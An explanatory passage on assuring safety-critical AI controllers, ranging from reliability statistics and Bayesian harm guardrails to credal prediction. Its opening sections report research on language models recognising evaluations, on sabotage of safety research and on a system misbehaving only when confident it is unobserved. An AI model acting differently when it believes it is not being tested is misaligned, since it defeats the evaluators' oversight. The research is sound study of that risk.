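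Current AI systems can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve language models transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real interactions, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model tested scored highest.

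These scores measure an ability that the models showed when asked. Li and colleagues did not test whether models use it unasked or behave differently because of it. They also could not check that the models answered honestly, and their real interactions came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. The scores therefore can't replace the 95 percent in the coverage calculation. A score of 0.89 doesn't mean that tests represent 11 percent of situations, and a system that misbehaved only when very confident it was in real use would not need to classify every case correctly.

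Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to make the tests harder to recognise. They built a realistic imitation of a coding assistant inside an AI company and ran it on tasks taken from their own institute's use of such an assistant. When asked to pick out the test from a pair of transcripts, the best model was right 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the tasks gave the models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell the tests from ordinary use. They often cited the stakes, which were higher than in the institute's ordinary work.

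The researchers say a system can recognise a test by its surroundings or by its task. Better imitation of the surroundings can fix the first problem. Recognising a test by its task does no damage if the same tasks are equally common in deployment, because the system would be just as suspicious there. Rare and dangerous tasks are unlikely to be as common in deployment as in tests, so realistic tests extend coverage mainly to ordinary situations. At the waterworks, an order to dose ten times the usual amount might look like a test to the system however well the engineers imitated the plant.

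Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, but they say they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test. It did so in 12.7 percent of cases when it did not reason first and 17.1 percent when it did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. The figure for GPT-5 was zero, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

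A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges about its own measurements of a language model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of all six models it examined. That does not show that the models use the distinction. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably infer what a model will say or do from what it represents internally. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers altered the internal signals related to recognising tests, and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed.

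Engineers can rule out this problem by design if the controller is simple enough. If the dose depends only on the current flow and chlorine readings, the same readings must produce the same dose in a test as in use. A language model receives far more input, and some of it may reveal that it is being tested. As a remedy, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last response and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried this, removing up to nine messages from the end, but how test-like the result appeared still depended on which company's model had written the original conversation.

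## How much can a partial belief and a failure-free record buy?

Suppose the tests cover every situation the controller will meet, and the controller behaves the same way in testing as in use. Then the only remaining doubt is statistical, and a long enough record should settle it. But for software in aircraft and nuclear plants, building that record can take longer than anyone could wait.

### A billion hours

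A common requirement for critical computer systems on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, do not think this figure unreasonable. Even if a system meets it, a fleet of a thousand aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in thirty years. They doubt that anyone can show that a system meets it. If failures occur at a constant unknown rate and the assessor starts from a prior meant to express complete ignorance, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

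$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. To have an even chance of another billion failure-free hours, testers must first observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or ten thousand copies for 114 years, to see one failure on average. Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one experimental program, the trend implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last would take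 about 340,000 years to appear.

The waterworks has a far easier target. Suppose the engineers start with a uniform prior, which treats every daily probability of an overdose as equally likely. After $n$ days without an overdose, the probability of one the next day is $1/(n+2)$. This falls to the limit of one in ten thousand after 9,998 days, or about 27 years.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that strong assurance has to start from strong beliefs. In their example, an assessor wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand hours. The assessor must essentially believe that conclusion before the test begins. They add that such beliefs need a scientific foundation.

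### One stated belief

In the early 1990s, British regulators had to license the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was a failure probability of at most one in ten thousand per *demand*, meaning each time the software has to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence, so the regulators accepted one in a thousand after a review of the whole plant. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, the reasoning seemed to be that someone who is fairly confident of the stronger claim can treat the weaker one as certain. They set out to find when this is justified.

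Their method is a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian assessor must supply a complete prior distribution over the failure probability. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs can give. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that these priors form a credal set. The worst result for the next demand is therefore an upper probability of harm.

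At the waterworks, let each day be one demand and let $\theta$ be the unknown daily probability of an overdose. The engineers state a single belief: with confidence $1-x$, $\theta$ is at most $y$. The probability of an overdose tomorrow is the average of $\theta$ under the prior. To make this average as large as possible, we move all the weight below $y$ up to $y$, and all the weight above $y$ up to 1. This gives

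$$\overline{P}(H) = (1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy.$$

With 95 percent confidence in one in ten thousand, the bound is 0.050095. It comes from the contamination formula with the engineers' doubt $x$ in place of $\epsilon$, and the doubt again accounts for almost all of the bound. The Sizewell reasoning therefore fails if it relies on beliefs alone. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert must be 99.91 percent confident of one in ten thousand to treat one in a thousand as certain.

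### A thousand clean days

Now suppose the plant runs for 1,000 independent days without an overdose. A plant that overdoses every day could not have produced this record, so the worst prior can no longer put the doubtful 5 percent at 1. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior still has just two points. One is at $y$, and the other is at some $z$ above it, chosen to maximise

$$y + (z-y)\,\frac{w_z}{w_y + w_z}, \qquad w_y = (1-x)(1-y)^n, \quad w_z = x(1-z)^n.$$

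The fraction is the share of the weight that remains at $z$ after the record. The clean record almost rules out a large $z$ but does not rule out a small one, which adds little to the risk.

| Daily overdose probability where the doubtful 5 percent sits | Overdose tomorrow, before the record | Overdose tomorrow, after 1,000 clean days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0501 | 0.000100 |
| 0.01 | 0.000595 | 0.000100 |
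| 0.0011 | 0.000150 | 0.000119 |
| 0.0002 | 0.000105 | 0.000105 |

The worst position is near one in a thousand, which gives a bound of about 1.2 in ten thousand. A thousand failure-free days have reduced the bound by a factor of about 420. Salako and Muhammad's more general formula, for the probability of surviving any number of future demands, gives the same bound for one day and an upper probability of about 0.107 for at least one overdose in the next thousand days.

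A short argument confirms the result for every prior in the set, not just those with two points. After $n$ clean days, the probability of an overdose tomorrow exceeds $y$ by

$$\frac{E[(\theta-y)(1-\theta)^n]}{E[(1-\theta)^n]}.$$

Values of $\theta$ up to $y$ add nothing positive to the numerator, and they contribute at least $(1-x)(1-y)^n$ to the denominator. Values above $y$ have a total weight of at most $x$. For these, $(\theta-y)(1-\theta)^n$ is never more than $(1-y)^n/(en)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. Hence

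$$\overline{P}(H \mid n \text{ clean days}) \le y + \frac{x}{1-x}\cdot\frac{1}{en}.$$

For the example, this gives 0.0001194, while the exact bound is 0.0001190.

The set is wide because the doubtful 5 percent of the weight can be anywhere above $y$, but every prior in it puts at least 95 percent on risks no higher than $y$. A fully vacuous set has no such minimum and stays vacuous however long the record gets. With the minimum, the failure-free record has to offset at most 5 percent of doubt, and it reduces the weight on the highest risks fastest.

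The floor also makes it possible to learn from an imperfect detector. With the near-ignorance prior, a detector that missed one overdose in a billion prevented learning. Here, if the detector missed half of all overdoses, the excess over $y$ would only double, from about 0.000019 to 0.000038. The engineers would still need to know that it misses no more than half, and that the misses are independent. A loose wire could make it miss every overdose, in which case a thousand days without a detection would be no evidence of safety.

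### The bound cannot fall below the belief

However many clean days follow, the bound stays above $y$, because the worst prior puts all the trusted weight exactly there. If the engineers are confident only that the risk is at most one in ten thousand, the waterworks can approach its limit but never meet it. They need a stronger belief, and the length of record they need then depends on both numbers:

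| Confidence in the stated risk | Clean days needed if the stated risk is one in a million | If it is one in 20,000 | If it is one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 37 | 74 | never enough |
| 95 percent | about 190 | about 380 | never enough |
| 90 percent | about 400 | about 790 | never enough |
| 50 percent | about 2,800 | about 5,600 | never enough |

Even an engineer who gives the nominal figure only a 50% chance of holding needs less than eight years of failure-free days, compared with 27 years under the uniform prior.

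Bishop and colleagues suggest another way to get below the floor. An expert may find it easier to believe that a simple, formally verified program has no faults at all than that a complicated program fails extremely rarely. In one example, the expert is 95 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the bound is 0.000519. If the expert assigns 90 of those 95 percentage points to the program having no faults, the bound falls to 0.000027, and it would keep falling towards zero with more failure-free demands.

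This could suit the software in the waterworks limiter, but not the whole plant, because valves and sensors wear out. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, similarly note that a car's tyre can burst however good its software is, so they set a lowest credible risk, with $10^{-15}$ per mile as an example.

### Cars, robots and aircraft

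Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car meets its engineering goal of a fatality risk of at most one in ten billion miles, a hundred times lower than the average human driver's. By their theorem, the assessor needs about 75 million miles without a fatality to become 95 percent confident that the risk is at most one in a hundred million miles. A classical test, which uses no prior belief, would need about 300 million. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo's cars had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

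The answer changes if the certificate reports the probability of a fatality on the next mile. With the same prior belief, about four million miles bring the upper probability down to one in a hundred million. But under the worst prior, there is then still a probability of about 4 percent that the risk is 26 times that figure. Every car with the same software would share that higher risk, so a regulator deciding whether to allow a large fleet might reasonably insist on the 75 million miles. Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as relative because the worst-case prior for one claim need not be the worst case for another.

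They also show how much a convenient prior can reduce the amount of testing required. In their example, the assessor wants about a 99 percent probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of risk, and take the worst case over all priors that match those probabilities. The requirement rises to 46,861. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior inside those ranges, for which an assessor may have no evidence.

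The 2018 paper *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* uses the method to set one transition probability in a larger model. The stated belief might be 90 percent confidence that a robot in a certain unsafe state has less than a one in a thousand chance of catastrophic failure. The transition probability is the worst-case average of that chance after a failure-free record, and a verifier can use it like any other.

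A regulator can build confidence in an aircraft type in stages. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), an aircraft type may make a hundred million flights or more over its lifetime, but flight tests before certification might provide evidence from only about a thousand. The regulator can initially require enough confidence for six months of flights by a small fleet. If no failures occur, those flights become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. This limits how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak, although confidence in the first passengers' safety still rests on little more than the prior belief.

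### Where the first 95 percent comes from

Zhao and colleagues would derive the initial confidence from the history of similar systems. If an assessor knows what fraction of those verified in a similar way turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation, the assessor can start with that fraction and should then lower it to allow for doubts about the data.

Littlewood and Strigini had already calculated how little such a history may support. Suppose a development method has succeeded on all $n$ of its previous projects, and the assessor started with no opinion about it. The probability that it succeeds on the next project is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so 95 percent confidence requires 18 successes out of 18. Each success must be a product that achieved the required reliability, which may itself take years to establish. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini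 knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products. Their calculation starts from a complete uniform prior, and a more conservative prior would support less confidence.

Misjudging the confidence does less damage than misjudging the risk it refers to. In the example with 1,000 clean days, if the engineers should have been only 80 percent confident instead of 95, the bound would rise from about 1.2 to 1.8 in ten thousand. But if they should have stated a risk of two in ten thousand instead of one, it would rise to about 2.2, and no further clean days could bring it below two. A thousand clean days are too few to distinguish these two risks, since the record is only about 10 percent more probable under the lower one. For the lowest risks, the certificate therefore depends on judging a probability in the extreme tail of a distribution, which Bishop and colleagues say experts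 do poorly.

### One overdose, or days that resemble each other

The bound can also become uninformative after a single failure. Suppose there is one overdose in 1,001 days. The engineers' belief allows a prior that puts the trusted 95 percent at a risk of zero, which the overdose rules out. All the remaining weight is then on the doubtful 5 percent, whose risk can be as close to one as we like, so the upper probability of an overdose is one. Salako and Muhammad show that no number of successes can make the bound informative again unless the assessor states more beliefs. For example, if the engineers could justify a lowest possible risk of one in ten million per day, the bound would be about 0.0054, which is informative but still 54 times the limit.

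The clean-day calculation also multiplies daily probabilities, which is valid only if the days are independent. If river conditions last ten days at a time and determine whether the controller overdoses throughout, 1,000 clean days amount to only 100 independent tests. The bound then rises from 1.2 to about 2.9 in ten thousand.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, for some stated beliefs that allow for dependence between runs, more failure-free runs eventually reduce the assessor's conservative confidence. A worse system whose runs nearly always repeat the previous result can go longer without failing than a good system with independent runs, which will fail sooner or later. After enough successes, the record becomes evidence for the worse system, so an assessor who cannot rule out such strong dependence may lose confidence.

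The record also has to show what kind of failure occurred. A safety monitor in a car can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should, but some logs record only that it made an error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them conservatively. When a monitor intervenes, assessors also have to work out what would have happened otherwise, because a safe stop doesn't prove the stop was necessary. The waterworks would have the same difficulty each time the limiter shut the valve.

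### A controller that changes every month

All these calculations assume that $\theta$ stays the same throughout the record and afterwards. That assumption fails for an AI controller that its developer retrains every month. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version, and says that each new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing of its own.

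If the engineers count only the current version, they never have more than 30 days without a failure before the next version replaces it. If they are 95 percent confident that each version's risk is at most one in a million, the bound after 30 days is about six in ten thousand, six times the limit. To meet the limit by the end of each month, they would have to be about 99.2 percent confident in every version before its first day, and the bound on that first day would still be about 80 in ten thousand.

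The engineers could try to carry the old record over to the updated version. Suppose the old version has run without failure for 1,000 days, and they are 99 percent confident that the update has not increased the risk. If the risk could otherwise have increased by any amount, the bound on the first day is about 0.01, and most of the benefit of the old record is lost. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an attempt to repair a fault can introduce a new one, with no limit on how much worse the system becomes.

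*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a milder change, in which a vehicle moves to an area with fewer difficult situations. The assessor starts with 80 percent confidence in the engineering goal and gives a weight of 0.9 to a belief that links the two areas. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, the conservative confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it to about 89.9 percent, where it levels off because the stated beliefs limit how much the old record can help.

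Developers might prefer to extrapolate from a falling failure rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo data on how often human drivers took over. Waymo kept updating its software during that period. Their 2020 paper recommends using these trends for planning but argues against basing safety decisions directly on them. An average improvement over many versions doesn't show that the latest version is an improvement.

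The most promising option is to keep part of the system fixed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate may be a reasonable first approximation if a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, prevents most of the accidents that the changing software would cause. At the waterworks, the engineers could leave the limiter unchanged while the developer retrains the controller, and apply their prior belief and their record to the limiter. But the limiter has to act whenever the controller requests a dangerous dose. A new version that does so ten times as often would place ten times as many demands on the limiter, possibly in conditions that its record does not include.

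## What do experiments show about the price of caution?

Each method so far has a setting for how much doubt to keep, such as a contamination weight or a limit on the priors. The waterworks examples show in theory what is lost by choosing a cautious setting. Researchers have also measured this loss in small simulated worlds and on collections of labelled photographs.

### Keeping every plausible theory

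*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a *guardrail*, a check that runs just before an AI system acts. The guardrail calculates an upper bound on the probability that the proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a chosen limit. It needs a list of theories about the world, each with a prior weight, and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. The bound then takes three steps:

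1. Rank the theories by their current weight, heaviest first.
2. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all theories ranked no lower, itself included.
3. Report the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives.

If $w_n$ is the weight of the theory in place $n$, the test in step 2 is

$$w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m.$$

When $\alpha$ is one, only the heaviest theory passes. A smaller $\alpha$ lets in more theories and never lowers the bound.

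Suppose the waterworks engineers give the nominal, meter and sensor models a third of the weight each and set $\alpha$ to 0.01. At first all three weights exceed $\alpha$, and the bound is the sensor model's 0.02. Each clean day moves a little weight away from the sensor model. After 194 clean days its weight is just under 0.01, so it drops out. The bound falls to the meter model's one in ten thousand, and the plant just passes. The meter model fits a clean record almost as well as the nominal model, so removing it would take about 127 years of clean days.

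If the true theory is on the list with prior weight $p$, and $\alpha$ is below $\delta p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true probability of harm does not exceed the bound for any action at any time. The relative-likelihood cut had such a guarantee only for a single pre-arranged check between two hypotheses.

The proof follows the true theory's weight $w$. After an observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns $1/w$ into

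$$\frac{1}{w'} = \frac{\sum_j w_j P_j(z)}{w\,P_*(z)},$$

where $P_*$ is the true theory's probability for $z$ and the sum runs over all theories. To find the average of this over the observations that the true theory produces, we multiply by $P_*(z)$ and add up over $z$. The factor $P_*(z)$ cancels, each $P_j$ adds up to at most one, and the result is at most $1/w$. So $1/w$ never rises on average. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville limits how far such a quantity can ever climb: its chance of reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. The paper compares it to a share price. If a share had a better than one in twenty chance of growing twentyfold, a buyer who waited for that moment and then sold would make money on average, so the price would have been rising on average after all.

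With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta p$. The combined weight in step 2 is at most one, so a theory with at least that much weight always passes the test. In the waterworks example, with three equally weighted models and $\delta$ at 0.05, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0167, and the engineers' choice of 0.01 is. If the sensor model is true, the chance of 194 clean days in a row is about 2 percent, within the 5 percent that the guarantee allows.

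### A fraction below 0.00005

With 1,024 equally weighted theories and the same $\delta$ of 0.05, the condition becomes

$$\alpha < \frac{0.05}{1024} \approx 0.000049.$$

A theory drops out only when its weight is less than about one part in 20,000 of the combined weight. Before any data arrive, each of the 1,024 theories has one part in 1,024, about twenty times that threshold, so they all pass and the bound is the highest probability of harm that any of them gives.

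How long that takes depends much more on the theory's risk than on the length of the list. The table assumes the nominal model has nearly all the remaining weight and every day is clean.

| Equally weighted theories | $\alpha$ must be below | Time to drop a theory with a daily risk of 0.02 | Time to drop one with a daily risk of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 260 days | 73 years |
| 1,024 | 0.000049 | 490 days | 137 years |
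| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 830 days | 231 years |

Making the list of theories a hundred times longer less than doubles the wait, because a bad theory's weight falls exponentially. But a theory that predicts a risk only twice the acceptable limit would keep the plant from passing within its lifetime.

Choosing $\alpha$ is also harder when the theories have unequal prior weights, because the choice depends on the weight of the true theory and the engineers don't know which theory that is. In practice they have to pick the smallest prior weight that they want the guarantee to cover. Suppose they favour simple theories and halve the weight for each extra bit in a theory's description. A theory with 30 extra bits then has about a billionth of the weight of the simplest one, and $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.00000000005 for the guarantee to cover it.

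The paper also gives a weaker bound that needs no ranking. If theory $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives harm the probability $h_i$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true probability of harm is at most

$$\max_i \frac{w_i\,h_i}{\delta p}.$$

This follows from the same fact about the true theory's weight. The true theory's $h$ equals $wh/w$, which is at most $wh/(\delta p)$, and the maximum over all theories is at least as large. With 1,024 theories and $\delta$ at 0.05, dividing by $\delta p$ means multiplying by 20,480. A theory with half the weight and a harm probability of one in a thousand then gives a bound of 10.24, which is above 1 and so excludes nothing. Even if the nominal model had all the weight, the bound would be $20{,}480 \times 0.000001$, or about 0.02, and the plant would fail. In the same situation, the bound with $\alpha$ is one in a million.

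### Ten machines that can explode

The experiment that comes with these theorems is a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine. An agent chooses one of ten machines at each step, for up to 25 steps. Each machine has ten features that are either on or off, and the agent can see them. A hidden list determines which features are worth a point. The reward is the number of those features that are on in the chosen machine, plus random noise with a standard deviation of one. Since each of the ten features may or may not be worth a point, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, theories about which features count, and the agent starts by weighting them equally.

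If the reward at any step exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which counts as harm. The researchers set the threshold to the average payout, before noise, of the best of ten random machines, about 4.1 points. They meant this to imitate cases where what a user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, which block an action if its estimated probability of an explosion is above a limit:

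- The ranked guardrail uses the bound with $\alpha$, at several values of $\alpha$.
- The product guardrail picks the theory for which weight times harm probability is highest, and uses that theory's harm probability. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, this eventually gives a sound bound, though nobody can tell from the theorem how long "eventually" is. The agent's choices here depend on what it has learned, so the condition fails.
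- The averaging guardrail uses the average harm probability over all theories, weighted by their current weights.
- The cheating guardrail, as the paper calls it, knows the hidden list and uses the true harm probability.

The ranked guardrail blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. As $\alpha$ approached one, it rarely blocked anything and explosions became frequent. Reward rose with the extra risk up to a point, but with a limit of 0.1 it began to fall again at high $\alpha$ because so many episodes ended early. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the results were similar to the averaging guardrail's, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The product guardrail was about as strict as the ranked one with a low $\alpha$.

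The rules of the game are enough to explain the refusals. Before the agent has played, if $\alpha$ is below 0.00005, all 1,024 theories count, including the one in which every feature pays. Under that theory, a machine with five features on explodes with a probability of about 0.81, while the average over all theories is about 0.14. For a machine with three features on, the worst case is 0.13 and the average is 0.02. With a limit of 0.1, the ranked guardrail therefore accepts only machines with at most two features on. In 57 percent of episodes none of the ten machines qualifies, so the episode ends before the first step. With the same limit, the averaging guardrail accepts machines with up to four features on, and finds no acceptable machine in about one percent of episodes.

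At a limit of 0.1, even the cheating guardrail often let the agent explode, because a risk of 0.1 per step grows to about 0.93 over 25 steps.

The researchers also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm, using an agent that chose machines at random and could neither explode nor be stopped. For large $\alpha$, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees, though at an $\alpha$ of 0.05 the guaranteed frequency is $1 - 0.05 \times 1{,}024$, a negative number. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall record came from safer actions, whose small probabilities are easy to overestimate. A regulator who checked such a guardrail against all the doses in a year could miss the same kind of failure on dangerous doses, because nearly all the doses would be ordinary.

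Part of the reason is that a large $\alpha$ keeps very few theories. At the start, when all weights are equal, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 keeps two of the 1,024 theories, and which two depends on how the program breaks ties. The "worst case" over those two can easily be below the average over all 1,024.

The experiment does not give a strong reason to prefer averaging, though. In each episode, the simulation drew the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent used as its prior. The weighted average was therefore the true long-run frequency of explosions, given what the agent had seen, so averaging had no error for caution to correct. Engineers at a real waterworks can't count on their prior being right in this way. The ranked guardrail is meant for cases where the prior is badly wrong, which this experiment did not test.

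### If nobody listed the true theory

The most serious objection to the guarantee is that it requires the true theory to be on the list with positive weight. The paper states this condition and gives an example of what can happen without it. A coin is fair, but the list contains only two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses accumulate, the weights never settle, and each theory repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to having all the weight.

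Suppose the harm is a fair coin landing heads, two theories give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A theory is dropped when the outcome it considers less likely leads by 12 tosses, which takes 144 tosses on average. Half the time, tails gets that lead first, so the 0.6 theory is dropped and the bound falls to 0.4, below the true probability of 0.5. Keeping the 0.6 theory, which overestimated the harm, would have made the bound sound.

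When observations are independent, the weight at least concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the theory that is closest on dry-weather records may predict floods very badly. The researchers hope later work can derive bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, so that no single theory has to be right about everything.

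The paper lists the opposite problem first among its open questions. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. At the waterworks, one such theory might predict an overdose whenever the controller requests exactly 137 grams per hour, a dose it has never tried. The guardrail blocks that dose because of the theory, so no observation can ever refute the theory. Nobody has yet found a limit on how much such theories can hamper an agent. The paper suggests using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which at the waterworks could be an experienced operator who sometimes doses by hand.

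The bound is also hard to compute for a realistic system. Finding the kept theories is much harder than approximating the weights, so engineers would probably train a neural network to estimate the bound. The theorem does not cover that network's errors, and an agent that proposes actions might learn to find them.

### What a detour costs

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reward is given up for caution in a simulated driving task. A car can take a short route across three hazardous squares, each with a 10 percent chance of a crash, or a long detour on which it never crashes. The short route earns 20.4 points on average but ends in a crash on about 27 percent of drives, while the detour always earns 14 points.

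The planner has to choose from old records, in which each hazardous square appears only $k$ times. It keeps every crash probability whose relative likelihood is at least 0.15. If the records contain no crash on a square, the upper probability of a crash there is

$$1 - 0.15^{1/k},$$

or 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. Löhr and colleagues compared three planners. One maximised the average reward according to the estimated crash probabilities, and it took the short route nearly always. Another used the same estimates but minimised the average loss over the worst tenth of outcomes. It drove into the hazard whenever the records happened to contain no crash, because its estimate was then zero. The cautious planner minimised the same tail loss over the whole credal set, and it never crashed, however many observations it had.

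Caution lowered the planner's reward by 6.4 points per drive, about 31 percent of the average reward. The hazard on this map is real, so the cautious planner never loses points to a false alarm. If the three squares had been harmless, the short route would have earned 32 points, and each detour would have earned 18 points less.

The detour was also available only because its squares had been tested many times. Every ordinary square appeared a thousand times in the records without a crash. The upper bound on the crash probability was still about 0.0019 per square, or 0.046 over the 25 squares of the detour. With only twenty observations of each square, the bound for the detour would have been about 0.91. The planner would then have had no route with a reassuring bound, much like the bandit guardrail on its first step.

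In a simulated hospital, the same researchers found a smaller downside to caution. The system decides whether to send a patient home, treat for flu or admit to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis counts as a loss of 20, while unnecessary precautions count as a loss of 6 to 8. The training data included only about six patients from a group whose sepsis looks unusual. Compared with a system that trusted its estimates and minimised the average loss, the credal method reduced the average loss in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the overall average only from 1.63 to 1.97.

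Applying the same cautious decision rule to credal sets from an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks, raised the average loss to about three times the original, because that system sent nearly every patient to intensive care. The increase therefore depended heavily on whether the sets were wide only for patients who were hard to judge. With thirty unusual cases in the training data instead of six, the two kinds of set performed almost equally well.

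### Coverage and efficiency on photographs

None of these experiments measures how often a credal set contains the truth for each input. For that, a researcher needs to know the true distribution, at least approximately. Image classifiers offer a way. A *credal predictor* takes a photograph and returns a credal set over its possible labels, usually as a lower and an upper probability for each label. *Coverage* is the share of photographs for which the true distribution lies in the set. *Efficiency*, as defined by Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, is one minus the average width of the intervals:

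$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\overline{p}_k - \underline{p}_k\right)\right],$$

where $K$ is the number of labels. The vacuous set has a coverage of one and an efficiency of zero. A single predicted distribution has an efficiency of one, but its coverage is close to zero because it would have to be exactly right.

Experiments usually use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as ships, cats and dogs. The classifier learns from one label per photograph. A companion collection, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 labels from 2,571 people for the 10,000 test photographs, or about 51 per photograph. Researchers treat the share of people who chose each label as the photograph's true distribution. If 30 of 50 people see a cat and 20 see a dog, the set should contain the distribution with 0.6 on cat and 0.4 on dog.

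Hofman and colleagues build their sets from one trained network. For each label, they add a constant to the network's score for that label on every photograph, which makes the label more probable everywhere. They increase the constant until the likelihood of the training data falls to a chosen fraction of its maximum, called the relative-likelihood threshold. The label's probability at that point is its upper probability, and decreasing the constant until the likelihood falls to the same fraction gives the lower one. At a threshold of one, only the best-fitting network remains, and the sets widen towards the full range the adjustment can produce as the threshold approaches zero.

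Lowering the threshold turns narrow sets that often miss the human distribution into wide sets that usually contain it. On CIFAR-10, the method beat three older methods on both coverage and narrowness: an ensemble that takes the range of its members' predictions, an ensemble of Bayesian networks and a network trained to output intervals. At high coverage, it also beat an ensemble that applies the likelihood threshold to each member, and at medium coverage the two were about equal. Training took about 36 minutes, compared with 3.5 to 8.3 hours for the ensembles. On sentence pairs about which people disagree, the method was no better than the best alternative at producing either narrow sets or high coverage, but it was the only one that could reach both extremes.

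The newer method of Löhr and colleagues also kept high coverage with good efficiency on CIFAR-10H, across eight thresholds from zero to one. In *probly*, a software package with a benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared credal predictors on the same photographs and found that higher coverage came with larger sets. No method in these comparisons avoids this trade-off, though some get much more coverage than others from sets of the same size.

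High coverage on familiar photographs can also make a set useless as a warning that a photograph is unfamiliar. The 2026 work on decalibration tested whether wide sets identify photographs from other collections, which the network has never seen. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar photograph gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. At a strict threshold of 0.95, the scores were between 0.83 and 0.91. At thresholds of 0.6 and below, where the sets are wider and cover more, the scores were between 0.30 and 0.49, because the sets had become wide for familiar photographs too.

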